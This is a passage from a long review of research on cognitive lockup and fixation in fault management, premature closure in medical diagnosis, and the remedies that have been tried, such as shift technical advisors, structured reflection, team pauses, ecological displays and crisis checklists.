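Singh suggests that the crash may illustrate distraction and failed detection better than cognitive lockup. That is right if lockup requires people to notice the second problem and put it off, since nothing indicates that the crew noticed the final descent until the last seconds. The crash still counts as lockup under the broader definition. The two failures need different remedies. Someone has to watch for a second fault if people would otherwise miss it, but people who see it and carry on need a reason to switch. The NTSB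 found that the captain had not made sure that one pilot was monitoring the flight, which points to a failure to notice.

### Experiments with several faults

Moray and Rotenberg (1989) had participants supervise a simulated thermal-hydraulic system with four subsystems, and recorded their actions and eye movements. *Developing a Model of Cognitive Lockup for User Interface Engineering* (Mioch, Looije and Neerincx, 2010) describes two of the scenarios. In one, a single fault occurred in one subsystem. In the other, a second fault began in another subsystem before participants could have dealt with the first, and they took much longer to turn their attention to it than they had taken with the first.

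Some delay is inevitable, because a busy person cannot respond as fast as an idle one. The result shows that people dealt with the faults one at a time, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to do so.

In *The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making* (Kerstholt, Passenier and colleagues, 1996), participants supervised four independent subsystems of a ship and had to request information to diagnose each disturbance before correcting it. If another subsystem developed a fault, they could stabilize that subsystem to gain time for the diagnosis, much as Bluesky's engineers kept their site running before they knew the cause of the outage. Most participants did not use this option.

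This is better evidence of a mistake, because stabilizing the second subsystem did not require participants to give up on the first. However, they tended to stop monitoring while diagnosing, so some may not have known there was anything to stabilize. They also differed greatly in strategy and reasoning ability, so an average is a poor guide to any one operator.

In *Fault management in supervisory control* (Kerstholt and Passenier, 2000), 39 students on maritime courses diagnosed disturbances that could be real or false alarms. False alarms changed how often the students checked the subsystems and slowed their problem solving. The students also tended to handle disturbances one at a time, which was one reason they coped poorly when faults spread. Their task was probably much easier than coping with the flood of alarms at Three Mile Island.

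In a second experiment, 30 students used one of two decision aids that gave identical advice. One required them to enter the symptoms first, while the other gave the advice directly. Students with the second aid took more incorrect actions. The two groups later performed equally well without an aid, but those who had entered symptoms solved problems in a more structured way. These results are more relevant to how people diagnose a fault than to when they leave one for another.

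### Why people stay with the first fault

Moray and Rotenberg attributed staying on the first fault to limited capacity for processing information. *Sticking to plans* (Meij, 2004), a University of Amsterdam thesis, compared this explanation with the possibility that people could switch but decide not to. Participants fought fires on a simulated ship, and a second fire could break out while they were still dealing with the first.

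Mioch and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO report that participants did not neglect a second fire more when the first was more complicated. This is evidence against the idea that people stay on the first fault because they lack the capacity to switch, which would predict more neglect. Participants detected the second fire but left it until they had put out the first, so a failure to look could not explain the delay. But a fire on a ship display is probably easier to notice than a falling altimeter reading, so this result does not rule out a failure to look in a cockpit.

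*The effect of task load on the occurrence of cognitive lockup* (Looije and Mioch, 2011) measured how long 16 pilots in a realistic flight simulator took to start a new, high-priority task. The results suggest that time pressure and more tasks make lockup more likely, which gives some support to the limited-capacity explanation. But pilots with more to do may start a new task later simply because they are busy, so a delay alone doesn't establish lockup.

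Switching also has a cost. People are slower and less accurate just after they change tasks, and they have to work out where they were when they return. Mioch and colleagues built this into a computer model of a pilot, which changes tasks only if the new task's priority exceeds the current one's by more than the switching cost:

switching cost = base cost × (time pressure + number of active tasks)

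Time pressure is the time a task requires divided by the time available, and values below 0.75 count as zero in the model. Suppose the base cost is 5, watching a storm has a priority of 40, and a failed engine has a priority of 52. With two active tasks and no time pressure, the switching cost is 10, so the pilot turns to the engine. If time pressure on the storm task is 0.9, the cost rises to 14.5 and the pilot keeps watching the storm. The priority of a waiting task grows, so the pilot does eventually turn to the engine, but late.

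Meij's results support part of this account. Participants neglected the second fire much less when the benefits of switching clearly outweighed the drawbacks. But some still stayed with the first fire. People left it only when the drawbacks of switching were disproportionately small, so something besides those drawbacks was keeping them there.

One possible explanation is reluctance to leave a nearly finished task. Schreuder and Mioch, in *The effect of time pressure and task completion on the occurrence of cognitive lockup* (2011), tested this at TNO with 46 people and a similar fire-fighting task. Participants asked up to four questions about a fire and then chose a treatment. After they had asked either one or three questions, a second, urgent fire broke out. The experimenters set its deadline so that anyone who finished dealing with the first fire would lose the second.

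Participants finished the first fire anyway in 43 percent of scenarios when they had asked three questions, compared with 11 percent when they had asked only one. They also took longer to switch after three questions (5.9 seconds) than after one (4.1 seconds). Time pressure on the first fire had no significant effect on either measure, which conflicts with the model's formula and with the pilot study. However, the fire experiment used only fixed deadlines, and pressure that builds during a flight may have a different effect.

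The effect of being nearly finished has another possible explanation. Someone who has asked three questions needs less time to finish than someone who has asked one, so the urgent fire has less time to spread. Participants could not see the urgent fire's deadline, so some may have thought they could save both. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by comparing people who have ten seconds left on a long task with people who have ten seconds left on a short one.

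Effort already spent does not by itself explain lockup. According to Schreuder and Mioch, Meij found that people who had invested a lot were more likely to stay on a fault if they were close to finishing, but more likely to leave it if not. Meij suggested that time pressure caused this pattern, but the later experiment did not support that, so the pattern remains unexplained.

People may also misjudge which fault matters more. Schreuder and Mioch marked urgent fires with a different symbol and put three times as many points at stake, but participants still had to guess how long they could leave an urgent fire. When they met the same kinds of scenario a second time, they finished fighting the first fire in 21 percent of them, down from 34 percent, probably because they had learned from watching urgent fires burn down. Being nearly finished with the first fire still affected their choices the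 second time.

Together, the fire experiments suggest that people stay on the first problem more because they decide poorly than because they lack capacity. The best-supported influence on that decision is being close to finishing the first problem. However, the participants in the TNO experiment were mostly students and institute staff playing a short computer game, and Flight 401 shows that trained people can also miss the second problem altogether.

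### When finishing first is right

Handling faults in order is sometimes the best plan. Suppose a first fire needs ten more seconds of work and a second also needs ten. The table shows what happens with different deadlines, ignoring the cost of switching.

| Time left for first fire | Time left for second fire | Finish the first fire | Switch at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 13 seconds | Second fire lost | Both saved |
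| 12 seconds | 25 seconds | Both saved | First fire lost |
| 40 seconds | 30 seconds | Both saved | Both saved |
| 12 seconds | 13 seconds | Second fire lost | First fire lost |

Finishing the first repair before turning to the second fault is right in the second row, and it is sensible in the third because it avoids interrupting the repair. In the last row only one fault can be fixed, so the choice depends on which would do more damage. Finishing the first repair can also be right if the second alarm is a symptom of the first fault, since one repair will then clear both.

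People often have to decide whether to switch without knowing the second fault's deadline. In the TNO experiment, saving a normal fire earned one point and saving an urgent fire earned three, and losing a fire subtracted the same number. When the first fire was a normal one, nearly out and close to its own deadline, switching meant saving only the urgent fire, for a net two points. Finishing first would earn four points if the urgent fire could wait and lose two if it could not. Finishing first was therefore the better choice for anyone who thought the chance of saving both was above two-thirds.

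When the first fire had a generous deadline, participants could leave it, save the urgent fire and come back, so they had little reason to finish the first one before switching. They still finished it first about as often as they did otherwise. This suggests they were not simply calculating the odds, and is the experiment's strongest evidence that some of them stayed for no good reason.

People can divide their efforts better when the choice takes another form. In *The role of framing, agency and uncertainty in a focus‑divide dilemma* (Claydon, James and colleagues, 2023), participants chose where to park a fire truck between houses that were different distances apart. They came close to the best strategy, although people had chosen poorly in earlier versions of the problem. But the participants were planning ahead, which may be easier than abandoning a job halfway through.

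The crew of Flight 401 had plenty of time to circle while they dealt with the light, because the plane had left New York with 85,000 pounds of fuel and was expected to use about 42,000 on the way to Miami. They had far less time to stop the descent, since the plane hit the ground 94 seconds after the chime. They could have discovered the descent by glancing at an altimeter. Checking a second problem usually takes far less time than dealing with it, so it makes sense to check it immediately and then decide which problem to handle first.

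Stabilizing the second fault can remove the need to choose between the two. In the last row of the table, if one second of work would stop the second fire from spreading, the first fire would be out after 11 seconds, just within its deadline, and the second could be put out afterward. Most participants in the 1996 ship experiment had an option like this and did not use it.

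## Stopping too soon in medical diagnosis

Premature closure means accepting an explanation before doing enough to test it or its alternatives. It is a failure of diagnosis, whereas people who stay on one fault too long may still have diagnosed it correctly. Medical writers often call premature closure the most common cause of diagnostic error, and a main source for that claim is a 2005 study of 100 cases.

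### The hundred cases

In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) collected 100 diagnostic errors involving internists, who specialize in adult medicine. They found the cases through voluntary reports, hospitals' quality reviews and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. They counted a diagnosis as an error if it was unintentionally delayed, wrong or missed, according to *Medical errors and role of premature closure* (2005), a blog post about the study. Ninety of the patients were injured, and 33 of them died.

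The researchers read the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and sorted the causes into three groups. "No-fault" causes include diseases that appear in unusual ways. System causes include poor teamwork and inefficient procedures. Cognitive causes are faulty knowledge, faulty data gathering and faulty synthesis, which means putting the information together badly.

Seven of the 100 cases had only no-fault causes. In the other 93, the researchers identified 548 system or cognitive factors, about six per case. System factors contributed to 65 percent of the errors and cognitive factors to 74 percent, so 46 cases must have involved both. Premature closure was the most common single cause, and inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

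This ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. Graber and colleagues defined premature closure as a failure to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Nearly every doctor who settles on a wrong diagnosis has done that, whatever the reason. The study also included only cases with diagnostic errors. If doctors stop at the first plausible diagnosis in most cases and are usually right, early stopping will appear in most of their errors too, even if it does little harm overall. To tell whether it causes errors, a researcher would need to know how often doctors stop just as early and get the diagnosis right.

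### Counts that do not start from known errors

Later researchers have sampled patients and then looked for errors. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, by Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), two internists reviewed the records of 347 patients at five Swiss hospitals, in random order. Fifty-two patients (15 percent) had at least one diagnostic error. Doctors had considered the correct diagnosis late or not at all in 40 of these cases, and had given too much weight to another diagnosis in 26. Error rates are higher among sicker patients. Patient Safety Learning's *Diagnostic errors in hospitalised adults who died or were transferred to intensive care* (2024) summarizes a study of 2,428 such patients, 23 percent of whom had a missed or delayed diagnosis.

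The Swiss categories overlap with premature closure but don't isolate it, because a doctor who has never heard of a disease also fails to consider it. The reviewers often disagreed about whether an error had occurred. Working separately, both found an error in only 18 patients. They disagreed about 48 others, and after discussion they classed 32 of those cases as errors.

### From the first idea to the end of the search

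Doctors form hypotheses very early. Pelaccia and colleagues found that emergency physicians formed a quarter of their hypotheses before meeting the patient and three-quarters in the first five minutes of the encounter. Doctors can hardly avoid this, because without a hypothesis they would not know what to ask.

The first hypotheses then shape the questions. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, where misled physicians often missed a heart attack, participants who had heard a diagnosis beforehand also asked fewer questions, whether or not that diagnosis was correct. Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) report this finding in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, and they ran a similar experiment on paper. They gave medical interns six referral letters: two with a correct suggestion, two with an incorrect one and two with none.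 The interns listed an average of 1.85 possible diagnoses when the letter suggested nothing, 1.52 after a correct suggestion and 1.42 after an incorrect one.

Doctors who ask only about the condition they suspect tend to get answers that fit it. A doctor who suspects heart failure asks about swollen ankles and finds them, although many other conditions make ankles swell. The notes then contain no evidence against heart failure, partly because nobody has asked a question that could produce any. The diagnosis looks well supported, so the doctor stops searching. Finding a real abnormality can also end a search too soon. When Berbaum and colleagues added artificial nodules to chest scans, radiologists who had spotted one sometimes missed a second.

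A shorter list of possibilities does not always lead to a wrong answer. The interns in Staal's experiment were about as accurate after an incorrect suggestion as after none (average scores of 0.51 and 0.46 out of 1). That analysis included only 39 interns, so it could have missed a modest effect, but it did not show the large drop that Meyer and colleagues found.

### How a label hardens

Most hospital patients see several clinicians, who can come to treat a tentative diagnosis as settled as they hand the patient over. The Hospitalist's *An elderly woman with 'heart failure'* describes a patient whom an emergency department admitted for further diagnostic evaluation. The emergency resident ordered furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid, and told the night resident that the woman was "being admitted for a heart failure exacerbation." The night resident thus heard a diagnosis that the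 emergency team had not confirmed. The case ended badly. Mull, one of the physicians who reviewed it, lists "diagnostic momentum" among common errors. The term means that a label gains acceptance as it passes from one clinician to the next. Another case, whose title begins "Possible, Probable, Sure, Wrong," was published by AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality.

Repeating a diagnosis can make it seem more certain than the evidence warrants, even if no one reasons very badly. Suppose the odds of heart failure start out even, and a triage nurse's observations raise them to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. A resident copies the diagnosis into the notes without adding evidence, and a ward doctor copies it again. Someone who takes the three entries for three independent opinions will multiply 3 by 3 by 3 and get 27 to 1, or 96 percent, although the evidence still supports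 only 75 percent.

Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, looked at whether triage notes influenced doctors in 108,019 emergency visits to US veterans' hospitals. All the patients had a history of heart failure and arrived short of breath. The triage note mentioned heart failure in 4.1 percent of visits and gave only the symptom in the rest. Breathlessness can also come from a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. After adjusting for differences between patients, Ly and colleagues found that doctors tested for a clot in 8.8 percent of visits when the note mentioned heart failure and 13.4 percent when it didn't. When doctors did test, they did so about 15 minutes later if the note mentioned heart failure.

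Patients with the label were apparently about as likely to have a clot as those without it, so lower risk doesn't seem to justify testing them less. Within 30 days, doctors had diagnosed a clot in about 1.2 percent of patients with the label and 1.1 percent of those without. During the emergency visit itself, they diagnosed clots in 0.08 percent of patients with the label and 0.23 percent of those without.

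The evidence on testing is good, because the sample was large and the analysis compared visits to the same doctor. The evidence on missed clots is weaker, since the unadjusted rates imply that doctors found clots in the emergency department in only about two patients with the label. Patients who blamed their own heart failure may also have influenced both the nurse and the doctor. Even without the label, doctors recognized during the visit only about a fifth of the clots that were eventually diagnosed. Ly and colleagues think anchoring explains a small part of delayed diagnosis.

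### Bias or missing knowledge?

Graber and colleagues rarely blamed a lack of knowledge, but other reviewers often have. *Missed and delayed diagnoses in the ambulatory setting* examined 181 errors that led to malpractice claims. The reviewers, who knew how the litigation had ended, found failures of judgment in 79 percent and failures of knowledge in 48 percent. In *A Resident Morbidity and Mortality Conference Curriculum*, 24 residents analyzed their own cases. Twelve found anchoring and 11 found gaps in their knowledge.

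Those residents reported an average of 3.7 biases per case, but such counts depend heavily on hindsight. In the experiment by Zwaan and colleagues, physicians reported individual biases 73 to 125 percent more often when the case's ending implied a wrong diagnosis. They also disagreed about which biases were present, so a ranking of biases by frequency may reflect the reviewers as much as the doctors they reviewed. This objection applies to Graber's ranking because all 100 cases were known to have ended badly. It applies less to the Swiss count, whose reviewers read each record in chronological order, which reduces hindsight bias but doesn't remove it.

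Geoff Norman, a psychologist who studies medical reasoning, has long argued that knowledge matters more than bias in diagnosis. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues give knowledge the central role in diagnostic expertise. If diagnostic errors come from hasty intuition, doctors should do better when they slow down, and experience should not help much. If the errors come from missing knowledge, slowing down should make little difference, and doctors who know more should make fewer errors.

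Much of the evidence suggests that accurate diagnosis depends more on knowledge than on slow, careful reasoning. Gruppen and colleagues found that primary care physicians had the correct diagnosis from the patient's main complaint alone in 78 percent of cases. Sherbino and colleagues found that doctors spent less time on the cases they got right, and that those with higher scores on the licensing examination were more accurate. Doctors may answer faster when cases are easier, but in several studies, telling some doctors to hurry and others to be careful and thorough made no difference to accuracy. Severe time pressure did increase errors among novices. Groves and colleagues found that family physicians gathered and interpreted information less well than residents did, yet reached the right diagnosis more often because they started with better hypotheses.

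A second look doesn't help much either. Monteiro and colleagues let residents reconsider cases they had diagnosed quickly. The residents tended to choose the cases they had got wrong, so they had some sense of where their errors were, but they changed their diagnosis in only 8 percent of the wrong cases. Norman's side can reply that the residents lacked the relevant knowledge, which a second look wouldn't supply. Attachment to their first answers would produce the same result, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

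### Experiments that plant a misleading clue

Experimenters can avoid hindsight bias by deciding in advance what will mislead people. Mamede and colleagues had physicians study one set of cases and later diagnose others that looked similar but had different causes. The physicians often gave the new cases the earlier diagnosis. Studies in dermatology found that an earlier example can also help when the new case is of the same kind.

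Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, tried to observe premature closure directly by timing how long people read. They gave 58 medical students in the United Arab Emirates 12 written cases, each with separate screens for the history, physical examination and laboratory results. Some versions included a conspicuous clue to a wrong diagnosis. In a case of liver cirrhosis, for example, the patient had undergone prostate cancer surgery five years earlier, which might suggest the cancer had returned.

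| | No misleading clue | Clue at the start | Clue at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Share of answers giving the diagnosis the clue suggested | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Reading time per word (seconds) | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

Students read about 11 percent faster when the clue came first, as they would if they had already made up their minds. When it came last, their reading time did not differ significantly from normal, yet they gave the misleading diagnosis almost as often. Most of these errors therefore did not depend on students cutting their search short. Al Essa and colleagues accept that students could also have read faster because they were looking only for confirmation. The researchers had also told students to work quickly and said that first impressions are often correct, which may have enlarged the effect.

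In a reply, *The stories the data can tell*, Norman (2026) argues that the students may not have been biased. Earlier prostate cancer makes a recurrence more likely, so a sound reasoner should take it into account. Norman used AI to work out the probabilities for the cirrhosis case and reports that the clue raised the probability of the wrong diagnosis there too.

Norman's reply largely explains the wrong answers. It explains the faster reading less well, because a calculation that uses all the evidence gives the same result in any order. The faster reading might still be sensible, since someone who is fairly sure of a diagnosis has less need to read the rest closely. A more decisive experiment would put a finding that rules out the tempting diagnosis on the last screen and test whether students who saw the clue early overlook that finding more often.

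The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Al Essa and colleagues say that, in their other experiments, misleading clues had no effect on physicians who knew which findings distinguish the look-alike diseases. If so, physicians who lack this knowledge are easier to mislead, and it makes little sense to blame each error on either ignorance or a misleading clue. The experiments don't measure what share of hospital errors misleading information causes, and the case reviews are too unreliable to provide that figure. Calling premature closure a "leading cause" is therefore too strong. Doctors who get a diagnosis wrong have usually stopped too soon, but that doesn't explain why they stopped.

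### When treatment is also a test

On a hospital ward, as in a control room, the response to each action is further evidence. Written cases lack this evidence because the patient never gets worse and nobody can try a treatment. Marx and colleagues describe a patient with a fever and a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters. Doctors diagnosed a skin infection and gave antibiotics. An iodine allergy prevented the usual scan for a clot in the lungs, so they could not rule one out and also gave a blood thinner. Overnight the patient's blood pressure fell, and the doctors suspected a clot was the cause. The next morning surgeons operated for necrotizing fasciitis, an infection that rapidly destroys tissue. The patient's decline despite antibiotics was a reason to reconsider the diagnosis of the leg, but the doctors already had an explanation in the suspected clot.

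How much a failed treatment should count against a diagnosis depends on how often the treatment fails when the diagnosis is right. Suppose a doctor puts the odds of heart failure at 4 to 1 in favor, and furosemide eases breathing in 70 percent of patients who have it and 30 percent of those who don't. If the patient improves, the odds rise to about 9 to 1. If not, they fall to about 1.7 to 1. Heart failure is still the best guess, but the chance of something else has risen from 20 to 37 percent, and a doctor who had stopped looking for alternatives should resume the search.

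Improvement can also mislead, since furosemide may relieve a symptom even when the diagnosis is wrong. The Hospitalist notes that starting treatment before the cause is certain makes the diagnosis harder, much as adding ports at Bluesky removed a clue to which service was using them up. A treatment is therefore a better test if it works for few other conditions. Stating beforehand what response to expect and when also helps, because a poor response is easy to explain away afterward.

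Some of the medical findings transfer poorly to live faults. Quick diagnoses are often right partly because doctors have seen many similar patients, whereas an engineer may meet a particular kind of outage only once. The hospital counts also concern errors that unfold over days (the Swiss patients with a diagnostic error stayed a median of 12.5 days), so they are weak evidence of how often people stop searching too soon when they have only minutes. The risk that a tentative diagnosis will come to be treated as fact probably does transfer, since long incidents also involve handovers. An incoming engineer who hears "it's the database" needs to know whether someone tested that or only suspected it.

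## What has been tried to free human teams from a wrong diagnosis

Someone who takes over an incident can inherit an untested diagnosis, but can also correct it. Woods and colleagues report that fixations usually end when someone with a fresh view of the situation gets involved. Once that person points out the right answer, it seems obvious even to the people who were fixated.

To arrange this on purpose, they suggest adding someone with a different background, having some members form their views separately, or appointing a critic. They also suggest using displays that make it easier to see whether the team's actions are working. Medical schools have instead mostly tried to teach individuals to catch their own errors.

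### A fresh pair of eyes

The finding about newcomers comes from a 1987 study of successful and unsuccessful attempts to revise a wrong assessment. *Behind Human Error* repeats it without saying how many cases the study examined or how many of them a newcomer resolved. Some cases fit the finding. Mehler had the block valve closed soon after he reached Three Mile Island, and a second consultant found the misplaced tube in Glenda Logsdail's throat. The three crews in Roth's simulator study that found a better explanation are too few to add much evidence.

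Even an accurate count could exaggerate how much newcomers help. People who correct themselves within a minute or two are not classed as fixated, so the count includes only cases in which early self-correction failed. Suppose that responders make 100 wrong diagnoses and correct 80 of them almost at once. Of the other 20, newcomers correct 12, the original responders correct three, and nobody corrects five. Newcomers then account for 12 of the 15 fixations that are corrected, but only 12 of all 95 corrections. Newcomers also tend to arrive late, when there is more evidence against the wrong diagnosis than the first responders had.

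Case histories are also likely to leave out newcomers who changed nothing and those who talked a team out of a correct diagnosis, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Asking an outsider is probably still worth doing because it takes little effort. It makes sense to show them the evidence before telling them the team's diagnosis, since hearing a wrong diagnosis first misled many of Meyer's physicians.

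### The shift technical advisor

After Three Mile Island, US regulators tried to give every control room crew an independent view. In a letter to reactor owners, NRC (1979) required plants to provide a shift technical advisor or an acceptable alternative. The advisor would be on site, have engineering competence, assess accidents as they happened, and study operating experience, such as earlier incidents. The task force behind the idea wanted advisors not to operate the controls or command the crew, according to an NRC white paper that argues for having an independent observer.

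*Simulator experiments* (1984) describes an early test with 16 two-man crews at a simulated boiling water reactor. Half the crews had an advisor, and each crew handled four emergencies. The advisor had no significant effect on overall team performance. But the sample was small, and the emergencies were kinds that plants expect and have procedures for. The researchers scored the crews against those procedures, so the result is only weak evidence about whether an advisor can get a crew to abandon a wrong diagnosis.

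*Experiments performed in Halden simulators, the link between technology and crew roles* (Bye, 2020) describes later experiments at Halden, a Norwegian laboratory with a simulated control room. The advisor helped in some circumstances but did not improve crews' performance in general. This may be because the advisors had become ordinary team members, and shift supervisors delegated tasks to them. They appeared to have a better overview when they watched the crew on video from another room without talking to it. NRC's *Issue 175* records a similar concern that other duties during an event at a real plant could keep advisors from advising.

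Working close together may make people less independent. Gyrd Skraaning reanalyzed data from Halden in 2016 and found that crews who stayed at their own workstations did significantly better than crews who gathered around one. But crews may gather because they are already in trouble.

An advisor can still help, as the technical advisor to one of Roth's crews did. But regulators no longer treat the post as indispensable. In *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design*, Doane (2021) informed the NRC's commissioners of a company's proposal to run a new type of reactor without one, and of how NRC staff would approve it. The evidence against the way crews have used the post is stronger than the evidence against having an observer who stays out of the work.

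### Teaching people about bias

Courses on cognitive bias typically name the common biases and show how each can lead to a wrong diagnosis. Cognitive forcing adds a rule for situations where a particular bias is likely. For example, a doctor who finds one fracture on an X-ray must look for a second.

Sherbino and colleagues (2014) taught cognitive forcing to senior medical students and compared them with untaught students on computer-based cases. The training did not reduce diagnostic errors. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* cites a more encouraging result from Chew and colleagues, whose final-year students did significantly better than a control group after learning about biases. That study was a quasi-experiment with only five cases, each built around a common bias. Students who have just learned about biases will expect the next case to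 involve one, but they won't have that clue on a ward.

Recent reviews of debiasing reach different conclusions. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, writes that the research is mixed but tends to show a benefit across various outcome measures. A 2026 review for veterinary teachers, *Teaching common cognitive biases and associated errors in veterinary neurologic diagnosis*, finds that many current methods have little or no effect on diagnostic accuracy or medical error. Both could be right, since students can get better at recognizing biases without getting better at diagnosis. The finding on accuracy and error matters more to patients, and it agrees with the earlier review by Norman and colleagues.

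There is also much less research on remedies than on biases. *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making* (2026) cites a review of 77 nursing studies, only five of which tested a remedy. *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings* (2025) identified 38 biases and shortcuts in surgery but found remedies in only two studies, one using reviews of diagnoses and the other using mindfulness. It rates the evidence as low in quality, partly because about half the studies relied on surveys. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (2025) notes that researchers have studied doctors' thinking mainly in experiments and simulations, so good results may not carry over to hospitals.

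In *21st European Annual Conference on Human Decision Making and Control* (Johnson, 2002), Naikar and Saunders propose training military aircrew to recover from mistakes. They observed that Australian crews practiced coping with broken equipment far more than with their own mistakes. In one existing exercise, a flying instructor secretly enters the wrong weapons setting to see if the pilot notices, and usually corrects it before the attack if the pilot doesn't. Naikar and Saunders would leave the error in place, so that the pilot has to recognize the later signs of trouble and recover. This is closer to what a fixated person needs to do than learning the names of biases. They call their first applications encouraging but don't report whether pilots recover more often.

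### Reflecting on a case

Structured reflection replaces a general warning with specific questions. In Mamede and colleagues' version, doctors write down a first diagnosis and list the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those that should be present but aren't. They then assume the first diagnosis is wrong, name some alternatives, and make the same lists for each before choosing.

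In a 2010 experiment by Mamede and colleagues, 36 internal medicine residents diagnosed written cases, some of which resembled cases they had just seen. Second-year residents tended to be misled by the resemblance, and reflection guided by questions improved their accuracy. Monteiro's residents, by contrast, reconsidered their answers without such questions and rarely changed the wrong ones. The questions may matter more than the extra time, because doctors return to findings they skipped in order to answer them. But the two experiments used different cases and residents, so the comparison is only suggestive.

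Considering the opposite is a shorter exercise. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave students with firm views on the death penalty some research that supported their views and some that didn't. Students told to be fair still favored the research they agreed with. The bias largely disappeared among students who had to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. An engineer who blames new code could do this when rolling it back doesn't stop the errors. If the errors had stopped, the engineer would have counted that as proof, so their continuing should count as some evidence against the diagnosis.

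*Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) recommends delaying the final decision or starting with several hypotheses to counter anchoring, and guided reflection or considering the opposite to counter confirmation bias. Choosing between these remedies during an incident would be hard, because even experts who study a written case at leisure can't agree on which bias it shows.

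These experiments used written material, which does not get worse while someone thinks about it. In a live emergency, reflection takes time away from treatment, as the search for a cause did for some of Schwid and O'Donnell's anesthesiologists. A full set of lists therefore best suits faults that are already stabilized. During the emergency, a responder may have time for only one of the questions, and the most useful is probably "Which expected finding is missing?"

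### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

A devil's advocate is a team member whose job is to argue against the team's view. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared people playing this role with people who really disagreed, and found that the sincere dissenters led others to produce more original ideas. One plausible reason is that group members know the devil's advocate doesn't believe the objections, so they answer them without taking them seriously. But the study used discussions and measured the thinking that dissent provoked, not whether a group found a fault in time.

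A leader can't order sincere disagreement, but can avoid discouraging people who voice it, such as the colleague who asked about Logsdail's breathing tube and then let the matter drop.

Assigning someone a check may work better than assigning them an opinion. Someone told to read out the carbon dioxide trace every minute doesn't have to believe the tube is misplaced or contradict a superior. A flat trace is just as informative whoever reports it. Crew J in Roth's study ruled out the pump seals with a quick check of this kind.

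### Pausing to compare notes

Instructors in anesthesia also teach a short team pause, sometimes called "10 seconds for 10 minutes." The leader stops the work for about ten seconds, states the problem and the leading diagnosis, asks whether anyone sees it differently, and sets out a plan for the next ten minutes. The pause gives quieter people a chance to speak and reveals when two people are working on different assumptions.

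Bye gives some indirect evidence that such consultation helps. Raters at Halden scored crews on how well they consulted one another, shared leadership and backed one another up. In complex accidents, crews with higher scores reached a diagnosis faster, with a correlation of −0.60 between score and time. In textbook accidents the correlation was 0.01, which makes sense because a crew facing a familiar fault can follow its procedure and has less to discuss. But raters may also see a crew as a better team because it is already solving the problem.

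Talking doesn't guarantee a better answer either. It led Crew J to the alarm it had missed, but it didn't help Crew E. A pause is most likely to help if it ends with someone checking something. The effect of pausing on fixation is uncertain, but a ten-second delay matters little unless the patient needs treatment immediately.

### Showing whether the goal is being met

Woods and colleagues observe that people who fail to revise their diagnosis often have poor feedback on whether they are achieving their goals. At Three Mile Island, for example, no gauge showed whether water still covered the core. A display of water in and water out would have shown a net loss of more than 220 gallons a minute, whatever anyone believed about the valve. But it would have required measuring the flow through that valve, which the panel light did not do.

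Ecological displays use this principle. They show physical relations, such as the balance between what enters and leaves a system, whereas conventional displays show separate readings. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested them with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. The displays had a marked advantage when operators were monitoring for events the designers had not anticipated. This is encouraging because garden-path problems tend to be unanticipated, but noticing that something is wrong is only the first step toward giving up a diagnosis.

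A display can also give false reassurance. In another study that Bye describes, computerized procedures automatically marked each requirement with a green check mark if it was met and a red X if it wasn't. The researchers made some of the marks wrong. Participants caught the false X's but not the false check marks. They were unlicensed operators at a training center. A crew at a real plant's simulator avoided the problem by checking everything, as its rules required. But this takes time, and computerized procedures can already add to a supervisor's workload.

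### Checklists for a named emergency

Crisis checklists have the most impressive trial of these remedies. Arriaga and colleagues (2013) had 17 operating-room teams manage 106 simulated crises. Each team had checklists for half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the rest (AHRQ 2013). Teams missed 6 percent of the critical steps with checklists and 23 percent without them. Every team did better with checklists, and 97 percent of participants said they would want the checklist used if they were the patient.

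Several other trials have tested similar aids. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* summarizes two trials in simulated hospitals, and *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* reports one in which primary care staff handled simulated emergencies at their own workplaces.

| Setting of the simulated emergencies | Measure | Without the aid | With the aid |
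|---|---|---|---|
| Operating room (Arriaga) | Critical steps missed | 23% | 6% |
| Surgical ward | Critical steps missed | 33% | 10% |
| Intensive care unit | Key items performed | 7 | 9 |
| Primary care workplace | Care delivered | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The primary care result may differ because the staff lacked practical skills that a list can't supply. They used the adrenaline auto-injector incorrectly 76 percent of the time, and many teams struggled to ventilate the patient with a bag and mask. The operating-room and intensive-care trials also took place in simulations, with volunteers who may have been keener than average. Siddiqui, Ng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Impact of Critical Event Checklists on Anaesthetist Performance* that people often use such aids inconsistently even when they have them.

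All of these trials measured whether people carried out the right steps, not whether they found out what was wrong. Arriaga's scenarios, as listed by NEJM Clinician, included anaphylaxis, malignant hyperthermia (a dangerous reaction to anesthetic drugs), air embolism and cardiac arrest. Cardiac arrest shows on the monitor, so anyone can pick the right checklist. But a team will open the anaphylaxis checklist only if it suspects anaphylaxis, and 60 percent of the anesthesiologists in Schwid and O'Donnell's study missed the diagnosis.

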